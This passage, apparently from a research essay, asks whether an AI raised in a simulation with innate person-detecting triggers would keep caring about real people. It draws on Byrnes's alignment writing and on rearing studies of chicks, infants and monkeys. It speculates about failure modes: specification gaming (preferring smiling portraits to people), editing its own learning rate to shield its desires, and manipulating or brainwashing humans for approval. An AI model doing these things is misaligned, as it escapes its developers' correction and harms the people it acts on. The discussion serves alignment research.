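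Engineers could lower the threshold, but to get back to 93% hits they would have to set it at −0.5, where the trigger fires on 69% of objects. Lowering the threshold works well if every score has dropped by the same amount, for instance because the real camera is darker, but not if people have become harder to tell from objects.

Adding triggers helps more. If separate detectors for faces, voices and gait each caught 31% of real people, and their misses were independent, at least one would fire in 67% of encounters, with false alarms on 19% of objects. But the misses won't be fully independent, because someone far away is hard to see and hear.

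A learned assessor could keep the concern going when the trigger fails. Suppose it learned in the simulation to output 0.93 for a person, which is how often the trigger fired. After release it keeps learning at a rate of 0.01 per encounter, and each miss counts as a label of 0. With the 31% trigger, its average output after *n* encounters is

*p* = 0.31 + 0.62 × 0.99ⁿ

This gives an output of about 0.54 after 100 encounters and 0.34 after 300, so an AI that met thirty people a day would lose most of its response in ten days. With the 69% trigger, the output levels off at 0.69, so the AI would keep about three-quarters of its response.

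The average can hide a worse failure, in which the trigger misses the same people every time, perhaps because it depends on a certain skin texture. The assessor can then learn to recognize those people, and its output goes toward 0 for them and toward 1 for others. The AI becomes indifferent to a stable group instead of slightly less concerned about everybody.

If developers freeze the assessor at release, its output stays at 0.93 only when its learned features respond to real people as they did to rendered ones. If those features are 60% as active, the output drops to 0.56 on the first day and stays there.

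The table sets out the combinations, treating each condition as a simple yes or no.

| Does the trigger fire on real people? | Does the learned concept carry over? | If training continues | If training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Concern lasts and adapts to real people | Concern lasts until the AI's concepts change |
| Yes | No | Concern for absent people is weak at first, then the assessor relearns it | The AI reacts to people in view but not to the thought of absent ones |
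| No | Yes | Concern starts strong, then fades if misses count as corrections | Concern lasts, resting on learned features alone |
| No | No | No concern, and no labels from which to rebuild it | No concern |

Developers should worry most about the case where the trigger fails, the learned concept is good, and training continues. In that case, the AI would do well on any test of its concern on the day of release, but might do poorly a few weeks later even if nobody had deliberately changed it.

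### When a miss counts as a correction

Whether the concern fades depends on when the assessor learns, and Byrnes has described this in two ways that give different results. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, an assessor for things seen learns whenever someone is attending to what is in view. An AI looking straight at a real person is doing this, so its assessor is learning. If the trigger doesn't fire, the assessor learns to respond less to that person, and the concern fades as in the example.

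*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), also by Byrnes, has a narrower rule. The brain's trained model for detecting conspecifics updates only when the senses pick up something that matches the hardwired cues for a person. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it keeps running and can still respond to a thought.

Byrnes uses this rule to explain a puzzle about compassion. He imagines an all-powerful being called Omega, who offers to vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens and give Byrnes's spouse a small bubble tea in return. The aliens are too far away to ever affect anyone on Earth, and nobody would find out. They also have no faces and talk by gurgling, so they wouldn't set off any human detector even if they landed. Byrnes says he would still refuse. He argues that this is because people learn compassion when other people are present, and don't unlearn it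 when nobody is.

Under the narrower rule, a trigger that misses real people can't reduce the concern, because the system can't distinguish a miss from an empty room and learns from neither. The assessor in the example would stay at 0.93. But if it learns only when the trigger fires, nearly all its labels are positive, and it has little chance to learn what isn't a person. In the earlier spider example, the kitchen stopped being associated with alarm only because quiet mornings there counted as zeros. Byrnes calls his account oversimplified, and it probably needs some source of negative labels, such as scenes independently known to be empty. Developers could easily supply these in a simulation, where the program keeps a record of every character and object, but they would lose that source once the AI left the simulation.

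The assessor's own output can also sustain the reaction. In what Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode", the steering subsystem accepts the assessor's guess as its signal. Suppose the reaction occurs whenever the trigger fires or the assessor's output is above 0.5, and the reaction serves as the assessor's training label. If the output is 0.93 when the AI first meets real people, every encounter produces a positive label, and the output climbs to 1 even if the trigger never fires. If the output starts at 0.4, an encounter produces a positive label only when the trigger fires, and the output falls to 0.31. A moderate difference in how well the learned concept initially carries over could therefore determine how much the AI cares about people for the rest of its life.

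The loop preserves errors equally well. Byrnes connects it to what the blogger Scott Alexander calls "trapped priors". If just thinking of a spider causes strong alarm, nothing in the brain signals that garden spiders are harmless. The fear may persist through thousands of harmless encounters, and removing it may take carefully designed exposure therapy. By the same logic, an AI that learned in the simulation to respond to mannequins at 0.6 would soon respond to them at 1.

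Byrnes has considered a rule like this for the gosling, in which the assessor's confidence that the mother is in view rises to 100% whenever it exceeds 95%. He thought this might keep the assessor tracking the mother while the gosling's other concepts changed, but that the assessor might also slowly go wrong until it was responding to patterns in noise.

### Freezing against continued training

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* discusses a more general version of the choice between freezing an assessor and training it further. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would have two learning processes running all the time. One learns facts, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other changes what the AI wants, as when a person tries a new activity, enjoys it, and wants to do it again. An AI that stopped learning facts would be of little use, but developers could stop or limit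 the changes to an AI's desires.

Continued training fits the AI's desires ever more closely to what its reward function measures, including the function's mistakes. If signs of human happiness bring reward, the AI can get more reward by forcing people to display them, which is called specification gaming. A trigger for faces is easy to exploit in this way. An AI that had thoroughly learned the trigger's quirks might come to prefer smiling portraits to real people, because the portraits always smile.

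The result of freezing an AI's desires is hard to predict because it depends on what the AI happened to learn early and when its developers froze them. Byrnes considers this a minor problem. The major one arises as the AI keeps learning. Concepts are loose bundles of associations, and sooner or later the AI meets a case that fits some of them and not others. A human would think it over and consult their social instincts again, but an AI with frozen desires can't. Byrnes says the outcome depends on the code, and he can imagine the AI forming a preference almost at random or disliking every option. It might also replace the old concept with new ones, which would start out neutral and leave it indifferent.

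The last possibility is a particular concern when an AI moves out of a simulation. An AI from a cartoon world would have good reason to form a new concept for real people, because their textures would be unfamiliar. It could then learn a great deal about them, but the frozen assessor would have no weights for anything it learned.

A related objection, from a reader of Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, is that the learned features that feed an assessor may change as the AI learns. An assessor that never updates would then gradually lose accuracy, even if people looked the same as before. Byrnes thought this was possible, though he noted that artificial networks are much more prone than brains to lose old learning in this way. He doubted that the drift could be fixed directly, because once the original labels are gone, there is no independent standard to correct it against.

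In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls the choice of whether to keep updating an AI's gut reactions the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose a system labels things as good or bad, or honest or dishonest, and the labels shape those reactions. If the updates continue, the labels eventually stop matching what the designers intended because the world changes, for example through a new technology. If the updates stop, the AI's understanding keeps changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they once did.

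He describes repeatedly rejecting one approach because of one of these risks, then rejecting the next because of the other, until the problem seemed to have no solution. He now regards both risks as unavoidable, and thinks human societies would face them even without AI. If he has to choose, he would mostly let the updates continue, as they do in people. He also hopes to delay part of the problem by having the AI think about dangerous technologies and discuss them with humans before anyone builds them. He grants that this is only a partial answer, since hard thinking about philosophy could upset an AI's concepts without any new technology.

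An AI raised in a simulation gets no such delay. Nearly everything it sees changes at once when it leaves, so its developers have to decide about updates before it meets a real person.

A compromise would be to stop learning at the right moment, but Byrnes thinks that setting the learning rate to zero after a fixed time is too crude. He prefers limits that block some updates and allow others, like the rule that the conspecific detector learns only when people are present. Stopping early helps in ordinary machine learning because a model tends to learn the real pattern before the noise, but he doubts that desires work this way. An AI would probably learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people get visibly annoyed when they catch it. An assessor in a simulation might similarly learn the characters' smooth skin before anything deeper about them, and stopping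 early would then preserve the wrong lesson.

He also expects less from freezing now. He used to associate limited updating with humanlike kindness, but in 2026 he called this a mistake. Limited updating by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion. The important feature of the Omega's aliens case is that the reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy.

The AI might control how its own desires change. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them, and an AI could similarly avoid experiences that would change its desires, or edit its own learning rate. This would protect its concern for people from a bad trigger if it already cares about people in general, but if it cares only about its childhood companions, it might avoid the encounters that would widen its concern.

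### How much of the childhood lasts

Byrnes expects the real world to shape the AI more than its early upbringing does, if training continues. A commenter on the 2025 essay had suggested treating the reward function as the start of a curriculum, in which people would teach the AI and talk to it, much as they raise children. Byrnes agreed that the training environment matters, but said the AI will end up in the real world, which is also a training environment and one that its programmers can hardly control.

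He gives the example of a mouse that learns that a certain smell comes before cheese. When the smell stops predicting cheese, the mouse unlearns the association, whatever happened in its youth. He also cites identical twins, whose personalities are about as similar when they grow up in different families in the same country as when they grow up together. He concludes that parents don't permanently shape a child's personality and values to any measurable extent.

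The twin evidence has little bearing on a simulated childhood because the twins all grew up in families of real people, so their innate triggers presumably had normal input from birth. The mouse is a closer comparison, and it suggests that continued learning could work in either direction. An AI could recover from a strange childhood if its trigger fires on real people, or lose the benefit of a good one if the trigger doesn't.

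The loss would probably come in stages. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* explains that a desire persists only while it captures a lasting pattern in the rewards. If the assessor's response to people faded, thoughts about their suffering would stop producing negative rewards, and the wish to help them would fade some time later. For a while, the AI might go on helping people mostly from habit.

Byrnes does allow exceptions in which something learned early gets stuck, including imprinting and the self-sustaining fears described above. He is also unsure how much renewed contact a kind disposition needs. His 2026 notes include a dialogue with himself, in which a pessimist argues that people go wrong when they live without social contact or hold unchecked power, so niceness must need occasional grounding in real approval and consequences. An optimist replies that this may depend on a parameter engineers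 could adjust in an AI. If the pessimist is right, a frozen assessor would not be enough even with a perfect learned concept, and the triggers would have to keep working on real people for as long as the AI ran.

On this view, a simulated childhood is more useful for testing the design than for giving the AI a lasting character, which is close to how Cannell intends to use it for most agents. If so, an AI raised to be kind in a simulation might not stay kind after it is released.

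### Looking away

A trigger can also fail to fire because of what the AI does. The simplest way for the AI to get relief is to turn its camera away from someone who is suffering, but *Social drives 1* describes less obvious ways. The observer can keep looking but attend to the sufferer's deformities instead of the face, or think of the person as a kind of automaton, so that the conspecific flag never turns on. The observer can also come to see the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or find reasons to believe that they are doing fine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, usually without noticing, and that whichever attitude feels better has an advantage.

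Byrnes is puzzled that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people like to think of themselves as compassionate because others admire it. Anxiety also draws attention back to whatever is wrong, and love and a general interest in other people may help too. An AI with only the circuit for sympathy would have none of these other influences. Byrnes would add a drive for approval and some reward for paying attention to people, but he sees little use for building in love.

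Avoidance can do lasting damage when the trigger's failures to fire count as corrections to the assessor. Suppose the trigger still works on real people and fires on 93% of the faces it sees, but the AI habitually keeps faces out of view in half its encounters while still seeing the people. The trigger then fires in about 47% of encounters, and the assessor's output drifts down toward 0.47, even though engineers who tested the detector would find nothing wrong with it.

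An AI raised in a simulation might also have an unusually good excuse. If it learned that a program had generated the people it grew up with, it could find some relief in thinking that the real people it met later were automatons too.

One critic of the 2025 essay argued that people hardly need such subtle methods. For most of history, the critic wrote, almost nobody objected to slavery, although many lived with slaves and saw them suffer every day. Byrnes replied that indifference is the default for a learning system and needs no special explanation. He finds compassion surprising, and cites it to show that such a motive is possible, not that it is common. This is a fair answer, but the example still counts against relying on triggers alone, because the slaves' faces and voices were as human as anyone's and their owners' detectors presumably fired.

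In principle, the same incentive could make people imagine happy beings everywhere to share their joy. Byrnes struggles to find examples, and notes that people don't watch films in which the characters are happy and successful throughout. It may not be safe to assume the same of an AI that could easily produce such films for itself.

### Pictures of people

An AI raised in simulation needs triggers that fire on rendered people, but after release its designers would want it to care much less about photographs, films and game characters than about real people. Otherwise anyone with a video of a crying child could manipulate the AI, and it could satisfy its sympathy by playing films of happy people. Byrnes's alternative of raising the AI on online video has the same conflict, because the triggers have to fire on recorded people while the AI is learning from them.

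The confusion can also arise in the learned concepts. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes considers giving an AI a desire by finding the activity in its network that represents "human flourishing" and marking it as good. He then asks how anyone could know that the activity represents flourishing itself rather than a person saying those words in a YouTube video. An assessor that learned from footage could likewise end up responding to footage of people rather than to people themselves.

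Byrnes is less worried that an AI with the right concept would deliberately swap it for a fake. If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, Byrnes wouldn't make himself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he would judge that plan by what he values now, which is the actual moon. (One reader responded that humans fail at this all the time.) An AI that cared about people could reject a wall of portraits for the same reason, but only if what it cared about already excluded portraits.

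A detector that reads only pixels cannot always distinguish a real person from a recording, because it has to produce the same output for the same pixels. A recording played on a sufficiently sharp screen in front of the camera can produce practically the same image as the person would. A detector that fires on 93% of real people will then fire on 93% of such recordings. More training data or a larger network won't help, because the input contains no difference to learn.

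Most pictures have flaws that a detector could use to reject many of them. Posters have edges, screens reflect the room, and computer graphics often make skin too smooth. But a detector that rejected anything that looks like computer graphics would never fire on the simulated people during the upbringing, and it would become less useful afterward as graphics improved.

Movement is a better clue, because when a camera moves sideways past a real head, the ear comes into view and the nose shifts against the cheek, while a photograph moves as a single flat sheet. A detector that received video and a record of the camera's own movements could therefore reject most photographs and films. It could still accept the characters in a three-dimensional simulation, because an AI moving among them would see the same shifts. This would remove much of the conflict, but not for an AI that learns from online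 video, because the people it sees there are also flat images.

It would also misclassify some cases. A person on a video call looks flat but is real, while a mannequin or a game character seen through a virtual reality headset looks solid but isn't a real person. Checking whether the figure responds doesn't settle it either, since game characters respond and a sleeping person does not. The difference lies in how the image was produced, which may not be detectable from the image itself.

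Developers could tell the AI where its input comes from, with a separate signal for a camera, a video call, a recording or a game. During the AI's upbringing, the signal would mark the simulated characters as people. This works for input through channels the developers control, but not for a television in the camera's view.

The learned assessor could in principle learn not to respond to faces on television. The AI's learning subsystem will have a concept of television, so "on a screen" can be one of the assessor's inputs and acquire a negative weight that cancels the effect of the face. But the assessor will learn that weight only if it receives a label of 0 while the AI watches a film, and a trigger whose only input is pixels will supply a 1.

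Byrnes suggests, in a proposal he calls speculative, that realistic images generally seemed alive to adults and set off their social instincts until a cultural shift in the Near East around 1300 to 800 BC. He cites the way people fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues. This is thin evidence, since people can feed a statue as a ritual without feeling that it is alive. But if he is right, a culture can teach its members to stop responding to images as if they were alive, without any change in their innate detectors.

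There may also be a reason not to exclude fictional people completely. In the 2026 notes, Byrnes's optimist points out that people sometimes behave well because of how a cartoon character would see them. An AI that wanted the approval of real humans might brainwash them to get it, but it would gain nothing by trying to brainwash a character who doesn't exist. The pessimist objects that some people write fan fiction in which the hero compliments them. If the optimist is right, designers might want an AI to seek the approval of imaginary people without trying to relieve their suffering. That would be hard in Byrnes's model, because the wish for approval and the capacity for sympathy depend on the same conspecific flag, and an assessor that learned to ignore cartoon characters could weaken both.

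## Rearing experiments with newborn animals and infants

A chick can walk on the day it hatches and needs no parent to feed it, so researchers can raise one alone in a box where almost everything it sees comes from a computer. Nobody could do this with a child. These chicks have come closer to a simulated upbringing than other animals have. The experiments show what a young brain accepts as a companion and how firmly it keeps to its choice. They can't show whether an animal would come to care about a rendered companion, because the chicks usually become attached to a colored shape, and the attachment consists of staying near it.

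### Chicks raised with a screen

The psychologist Justin Wood built automated chambers to control what chicks learn from, and published his first results in 2013. *Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) describes each chamber as 66 cm long and 42 cm wide, with a monitor on each of two opposite walls. Wood kept solid objects out of the chamber, and chose grain as the food because a heap of grain has no fixed shape. A single virtual object rotated on one screen, once every six seconds, and switched to the other screen every two hours. Cameras in the ceiling recorded the chick day and night. *Filial Imprinting*, a 2026 review, points out that an imprinted animal learns to tell its companion from others. So Wood could later show the familiar object on one screen and a different one on the other, and measure where the chick spent its time.

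In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) found that chicks raised like this could recognize their object from new viewpoints, even if they had seen only three images of it, 15 degrees apart. Similarity between the images at the level of the retina or the first visual area of the brain would not explain this. So a learner can form a fairly robust concept from very little rendered input, which is an encouraging sign that concepts learned in a simulation could work outside it.

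The style of the rendering matters, though. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024) compared chicks raised with a virtual object that had surfaces and chicks raised with a line drawing of the same object. The chicks recognized the objects with surfaces but not the line drawings, even when they had seen the drawing rotate through a full circle. A learner raised in a very stylized world might therefore form poor concepts. But this limitation may be specific to the chick's visual system, and an artificial network might learn well from drawings.

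Chicks can also imprint on superficial features. In *Imprinting modulates processing of visual information in the visual wulst of chicks* (2006), chicks spent the day they hatched watching either a red circle or a blue square move across a flat screen. The next day they approached the figure they had watched and moved away from the other, as if trying to escape. The birds that had watched the red circle also approached a red square, but a blue circle attracted some of them and repelled others. Those that had watched the blue square fled from a red square. Color apparently counted for more than shape, though the birds could not have learned from experience which of the two identified their companion.

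The most relevant experiment would introduce a chick raised with an object on a screen to a solid version of that object, or to a live hen. Nobody seems to have published one. The existing results support opposite predictions. Wood and Wood's chicks recognized their object from new viewpoints, so they might also recognize a solid version. But the chicks in the 2006 study fled from unfamiliar shapes on the screen they had grown up with, and a hen would be far stranger to them than a blue square. The experiment would also need a comparison group raised with the solid object in the same chamber, since a chick might be frightened just by leaving the only room it has known.

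### What a chick prefers before it has seen anything

If researchers keep chicks in the dark until the test, any preference the chicks show for one sight over another must come from something other than visual experience. In the 1980s, Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn found that chicks with no experience of hens tend to approach a stuffed hen rather than an artificial object or a jumbled version of the hen. The head and neck attract them, and these don't have to be a hen's. In Johnson and Horn's tests, a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, an animal that eats chicks, worked about as well.

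Orsola Rosa-Salva, Giorgio Vallortigara and their colleagues tested faces more directly, using two-day-old chicks that had never seen another chick's face or the experimenter's. The chicks preferred pictures of human faces to scrambled pictures with matching colors and levels of detail, according to *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023), a review of how people and animals perceive life in simple shapes. Inexperienced chicks also favor plain shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. *Face detection mechanisms* (2024) reports that newly hatched tortoises prefer face-like patterns too, which suggests that the face detector may be an ancient feature of vertebrates. Tortoises get no care from their parents, so the detector presumably did not evolve just to attach infants to parents.

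These triggers are about as crude as Byrnes supposes, which helps with raising an AI in simulation. A detector that responds to a polecat, a human face and a shape that speeds up by itself is unlikely to need realistic skin. Such a detector also produces many false alarms, but they do little harm as long as the chick hatches beside its mother.

The trigger's role in learning is less clear. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* (2019) suggests that the early preferences increase a chick's exposure to its own kind while it is learning what they look like. On that view, the trigger only has to get the chick to look in the right direction, and the learning could work without it. In Byrnes's sketch, the trigger also supplies the label, so it would have to fire on a red circle before a chick could imprint on one. It might fire weakly on anything that moves. The screen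 experiments fit both accounts.

*Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks* (2018) comes closer to separating the trigger from the learning. Valproic acid is an epilepsy drug that raises a child's risk of autism if the mother takes it during pregnancy. The researchers exposed chick embryos to it, then placed each two-day-old chick in a running wheel between a stuffed hen and a scrambled one and measured how far it ran toward each. The drug removed the usual preference for the intact hen. In a separate experiment, treated chicks imprinted normally on a blue circle or a red triangle shown on a monitor for three days.

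The result favors the weaker role for the trigger, at least when there is nothing else to attach to. A defender of Byrnes's sketch could reply that the drug damaged the detector for heads but spared one for movement. Either way, testing an AI in a simulation that contains only people could fail to reveal that the detector meant to pick people out had stopped working, because the AI could still form attachments.

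### A companion that never responds

Wood's chicks imprinted on unresponsive shapes on a screen. But Loconsole and Regolin (2022), in *Here I am, why don’t you answer me?*, found that seeing a companion that doesn't respond isn't always enough for a chick to form a preference for it. Four-day-old chicks preferred a familiar cagemate to an unfamiliar chick, even if clear glass had separated them from the cagemate. When the glass was one-way, so that the cagemate could never see the chick being tested, no preference developed.

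The chick behind one-way glass saw a real, moving bird that differed from a normal companion only in not reacting to it. In a further experiment, Loconsole and Regolin paired chicks with an unresponsive companion and then tested them twice. The chicks showed no preference on day 2 but preferred the stranger on day 4.

The tasks differed from those in the screen experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A chick choosing between a red circle and a blue square needs only a rough idea of its companion. Telling one chick from another requires attention to small details, which an animal may give only to a companion worth interacting with. Chicks may also expect more from something that looks like a chick than from a circle. If either explanation applied to an AI, recorded video would be worse than live company at teaching it both to recognize familiar people and to want approval.

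### Newborn babies and three blobs

In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that human babies similarly combine a crude preference with later learning. In their two-process theory, a device called CONSPEC turns the newborn's gaze toward faces, and a separate system, CONLERN, learns what particular faces look like from the input it then receives. Turati (2002) explains that CONSPEC works by matching a template, the same triangle of three blobs that Byrnes took from Johnson.

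Newborns tend to look at face-like patterns, within minutes of birth in some studies. According to *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, most studies with still pictures find no such preference between one and three months of age, and it returns reliably after about three and a half months. *Face Perception During Early Infancy*, which used one standardized procedure on newborns and on infants of 6 and 12 weeks, interprets the changes as the cortex gradually gaining influence over a mechanism that is probably subcortical. This resembles Cannell's expectation that a learned model takes over from a proxy, except that for some weeks neither seems to control where the infant looks. Part of the gap may not be real, because babies of that age are fussy and their looking times vary a lot.

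Researchers have long argued about what the template contains. Turati and others suggested that newborns like any pattern with more in its upper half, and faces happen to be top-heavy. Teresa Farroni and colleagues reported in 2005 that newborns look longer at face-like patterns made of dark blobs on a light background than at the reverse, which makes sense if the blobs stand for shaded eyes and a mouth. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (2015) cautions that reversing the contrast may just make a pattern harder for a newborn to see. The distinction matters to an engineer because a detector for top-heavy patterns would fire on many things that aren't faces, while one that needed dark eyes on lighter skin could miss a face lit from below.

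The preference may not even be untrained, because most babies have seen faces for hours or days by the time a psychologist tests them. In *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?*, Damon, Laboissière and colleagues (2026) showed White babies in France, two to five days old, pairs of pictures with an adult's face and a newborn's. The babies strongly preferred the adult when both faces were White and upright, but not when the faces were Chinese or when the White faces were upside down. An inborn template of three blobs would not distinguish these cases. Damon and colleagues conclude that the babies had already learned what the faces around them looked like. The groups had only 21 to 23 babies each. The test also compared faces only with other faces, so the babies could still have a cruder inborn preference for faces over everything else.

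Early learning in one sense can also depend on a signal from another. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* (2018) describes experiments in which newborns preferred their mother's face to a stranger's only if they had both seen her and heard her speak after birth. A fetus hears its mother's voice for months, so the familiar voice could mark her face as worth learning. This is close to Byrnes's proposal, except that the baby has learned to recognize the voice. The finding also suggests that an AI with a poor face detector might still learn about faces if its voice detector worked.

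Other recent work makes the newborn preference look weaker than textbooks suggest. *Sex Differences in Face Looking Preferences at Birth* reports a test of 130 newborns, about 33 hours old on average, who saw a video of a face and an object. Girls looked longer at the face, but boys showed no preference. This sex difference may not be reliable. An article on the website GOOD, written by a member of the research team, describes a meta-analysis by Karson and colleagues of 40 experiments with nearly 2,000 infants. In the studies that timed how long infants looked at faces, which covered 667 infants, the results for boys and girls were nearly identical. But the meta-analysis compared the sexes, so it leaves open how strongly newborns of either sex prefer faces to other things. No meta-analysis from 2024 to 2026 seems to have addressed that question.

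### Shining a face into the womb

One way to rule out learning after birth is to test fetuses. In *The human fetus preferentially engages with face-like visual stimuli* (2017), Reid, Dunn and colleagues shone three red dots of light through the mother's abdomen, arranged like either an upright or an inverted face. They moved the dots slowly away from the fetus's head and used ultrasound to see whether the fetus turned to follow. Each pattern appeared five times. On average, the fetuses turned toward the upright pattern about once and toward the inverted one about half as often. They analyzed 39 of the 83 fetuses they had scanned, excluding the others mostly because the images were poor or the fetus seemed to be asleep.

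Scheel, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Methodological problems in a study of fetal visual perception*, raised objections about the light, the fetuses' behavior and the analysis. According to The Daily Beast's *The Viral ‘Fetuses Recognize Faces’ Theory Is Wrong*, nobody had checked whether the fetuses' eyes were open, and too little light may have reached those whose mothers had thicker tissue. The dots may have blurred into a single blob before reaching the fetuses.

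Reid's own formula makes it possible to estimate the blurring. It gives the width of a dot after it has passed through tissue of thickness *t*:

width = 2*t* × tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 0.41*t*

The dots were 15 mm apart. Behind 30 mm of tissue, slightly more than the study's average, each dot would be about 12 mm wide, so the three would barely stay separate. Beyond about 37 mm they would start to overlap, and the thickest tissue in the study was nearly 70 mm. Reid replies that even a blob is heavier at the top or the bottom, and that this may be all a newborn responds to. On that reading, the result still supports a top-heavy bias, but not a template with eyes and a mouth.

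The objection to the analysis is harder to settle. When Scheel and colleagues counted fetuses instead of head turns, only 21 of the 39 had turned more often toward the upright pattern. A fair coin tossed 39 times would give at least 21 heads more than a third of the time. The count is somewhat strict, since many fetuses turned only once or not at all and could easily have tied. But an effect that appears in the average but not in the count may depend on a few active fetuses.

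In their reply, *Correspondence* (2018), Reid's group defended their choices and called replication by another laboratory the best test. Nadja Reissland, a member of the original team, reported a similar result with nine fetuses in 2020. In *At First Sight* (2025), an independent group in Turin (Ronga, Poles and colleagues) used the same kind of light but tracked the lens of the eye instead of the head. In 17 fetuses at 37 weeks, the eyes moved in 66% of presentations of the face-like pattern and 52% of the inverted one. A comparison of three ages found the same tendency as early as 26 weeks.

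This makes it more likely that fetuses respond differently to the two patterns. The doctors who scored the scans didn't know which pattern the fetus was seeing, and a trial counted only if three of the four agreed. But each group in the age comparison had just eight or nine fetuses, after Ronga and colleagues excluded more than half of those recruited at 26 and 31 weeks. They also couldn't record which way the eyes moved, so they measured how much the fetus reacted, not whether it looked toward the light. They copied Reid's light, so the worry about blurring applies to their work too.

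The fetuses responded to bright dots on a dark background, the contrast that newborns in Farroni's study liked less. Reid and colleagues cite a computer model of the fetal visual system that predicts the strongest response to white dots on black. If that is right, either the preference reverses around birth or the fetal and newborn tests measure different things. The chicks kept in the dark are still better evidence for an untrained response to faces than any human study so far.

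### Monkeys that grew up without faces

Researchers can withhold faces from a monkey for much longer than from a human baby. In normally raised macaques, the cortical regions that specialize in faces develop slowly. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* (2017) reports brain scans of four infants that lived with their mothers in a room full of other monkeys. Two were scanned repeatedly, starting at ten days old. Regions that responded more to still pictures of faces than to pictures of objects first appeared at around 200 days.

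In *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) review an experiment they first published in 2017, in which their group raised newborn macaques without letting them see faces. Caretakers wore masks, and room dividers blocked the view of other monkeys, whom the infants could still hear and smell. After a year, the monkeys had no brain regions for faces, but they had regions for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places. In free viewing, normally raised monkeys looked mostly at faces, while the deprived monkeys looked mostly at hands.

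The monkeys' attention to hands makes sense, since hands were the most informative part of the people who fed them. The label that marked some sights as important didn't need to come from a face detector. This is a little worrying for a simulated upbringing, because an AI whose companions had crude, frozen faces and expressive hands might learn to read the hands, then pay too little attention to real people's faces.

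Yoichi Sugita had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 2008. He raised infant Japanese macaques for six months to two years without letting them see a face, human or monkey. When he showed them pictures, they looked at faces more than at objects and could tell individual faces of both species apart. After a month of seeing only human or only monkey faces, they preferred faces of that species and had trouble telling those of the other apart.

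The two results conflict less than they seem to. Face regions are a feature of the mature cortex, and their absence doesn't rule out a crude preference for faces elsewhere in the brain. Arcaro and Livingstone note that newborn primates look at face-like images before they have any face regions. The looking tests are harder to reconcile, because deprived monkeys favored faces in Sugita's experiment and hands in Arcaro and Livingstone's. But Sugita's monkeys were choosing between faces and objects, while Arcaro and Livingstone's could look at hands. A monkey could easily prefer a face to a clock and a hand to a face. The same monkeys would have to take both tests to show whether this explains the difference.

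The experiments clearly agree that the learned part depends heavily on what the animal sees. Arcaro and Livingstone argue that the cortex is born with maps of the visual field and a bias toward curved shapes near its center, and that the rest develops through experience. Young monkeys trained on human symbols develop regions for the symbols, and people who spent much of their childhood playing Pokémon have regions that respond to its characters. The learning subsystem can evidently learn to recognize rendered beings. If an AI's cortex-like part worked in the same way, it would build good concepts of the simulated people it grew up with, but it would still be unclear how much of that carries over to anyone else.

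### How long the window stays open

Sugita's monkeys changed their preferences after a month, but the face regions of Arcaro and Livingstone's monkeys never became as strong as those of normally raised monkeys, even though they saw faces after their year of deprivation. Arcaro and Livingstone suggest either that the monkeys had missed a critical period or that their later visual experience was still too different from normal. Human evidence complicates the idea of a strict critical period. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022) trained adults who had been blind from birth to recognize faces with a device that turns images into sound. After training, several brain areas that normally respond to faces reacted more to these faces than to other things conveyed in the same way. However, blind people have touched faces, and these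 adults already knew a great deal about them before the training.

Researchers can find when the sensitive period starts and ends in birds by changing a bird's company from one day to the next. *Peer attachment formation by systemic redox regulation with social training* (2013) describes an experiment that did this with 55 chicks, moving them between isolation and a group.

| First period | Second period | Behavior toward other chicks |
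|---|---|---|
| Group until day 6 | Alone, days 7–14 | Stayed attached |
| Group until day 2 | Alone, days 3–14 | Lost the attachment |
| Alone until day 6 | Group until day 16 | Became attached |
| Alone until day 7 | Group, days 8–15 | About half fled or froze |

The window for attachment to other chicks seems to lie between about day 6 and day 9, after the one for imprinting on a mother. Moving the chicks again after day 15 made no difference up to day 28. Two days of early company left no lasting attachment, but after company through day 6, the attachment survived more than a week of isolation. An assessor that stops learning after a critical period would produce this pattern, and one that learns only while other chicks are present would also produce it to some extent. The chicks that fled or froze are more informative, because about half of them didn't learn to treat their companions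 as company despite being with them all day for a week.

Thyroid hormone, and not just age, controls when the imprinting window opens and closes in chicks, according to research cited by *Red Junglefowl Chicks Seek Contact With Humans During Foraging Task*. The 2013 experiments produced attachments after the window had closed by combining social training with changes to the chicks' body chemistry. Ordinary reward may have some of the same effect. The junglefowl, wild relatives of the chicken, had met people early in life and been fed by them, and they still sought human contact at seven weeks. The researchers doubt that imprinting could last that long and think the birds had learned that people were good to be near.

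An AI that left its simulation after the sensitive period had ended could learn from ordinary reward that real people are useful, and approach them readily, without the attachment it had formed to its first companions. Experimenters could test whether the attachment itself can transfer by raising a chick with a screen past day 9 and then housing it with live chicks. They would need to keep the live chicks away from its food, so that it didn't learn to approach them for that reward.

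## Neural recordings of fast responses to faces and cries

An innate trigger can correct the learning subsystem only if learning doesn't change the trigger. If a face detector took its input from learned parts of the brain, its labels could drift as those parts changed. Byrnes therefore expects, in *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, that the superior colliculus detects faces from visual signals that bypass the cortex. Marblestone calls it "a separate and mostly innate visual system" in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*.

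Neuroscientists can check whether a neuron's response to faces is separate from processing elsewhere in the brain. They use an electrode to measure how soon the neuron responds to a face, and whether it still responds after they silence another part of the brain. It is much harder to check whether the response is innate, because the monkeys in these experiments were adults and had presumably seen faces all their lives.

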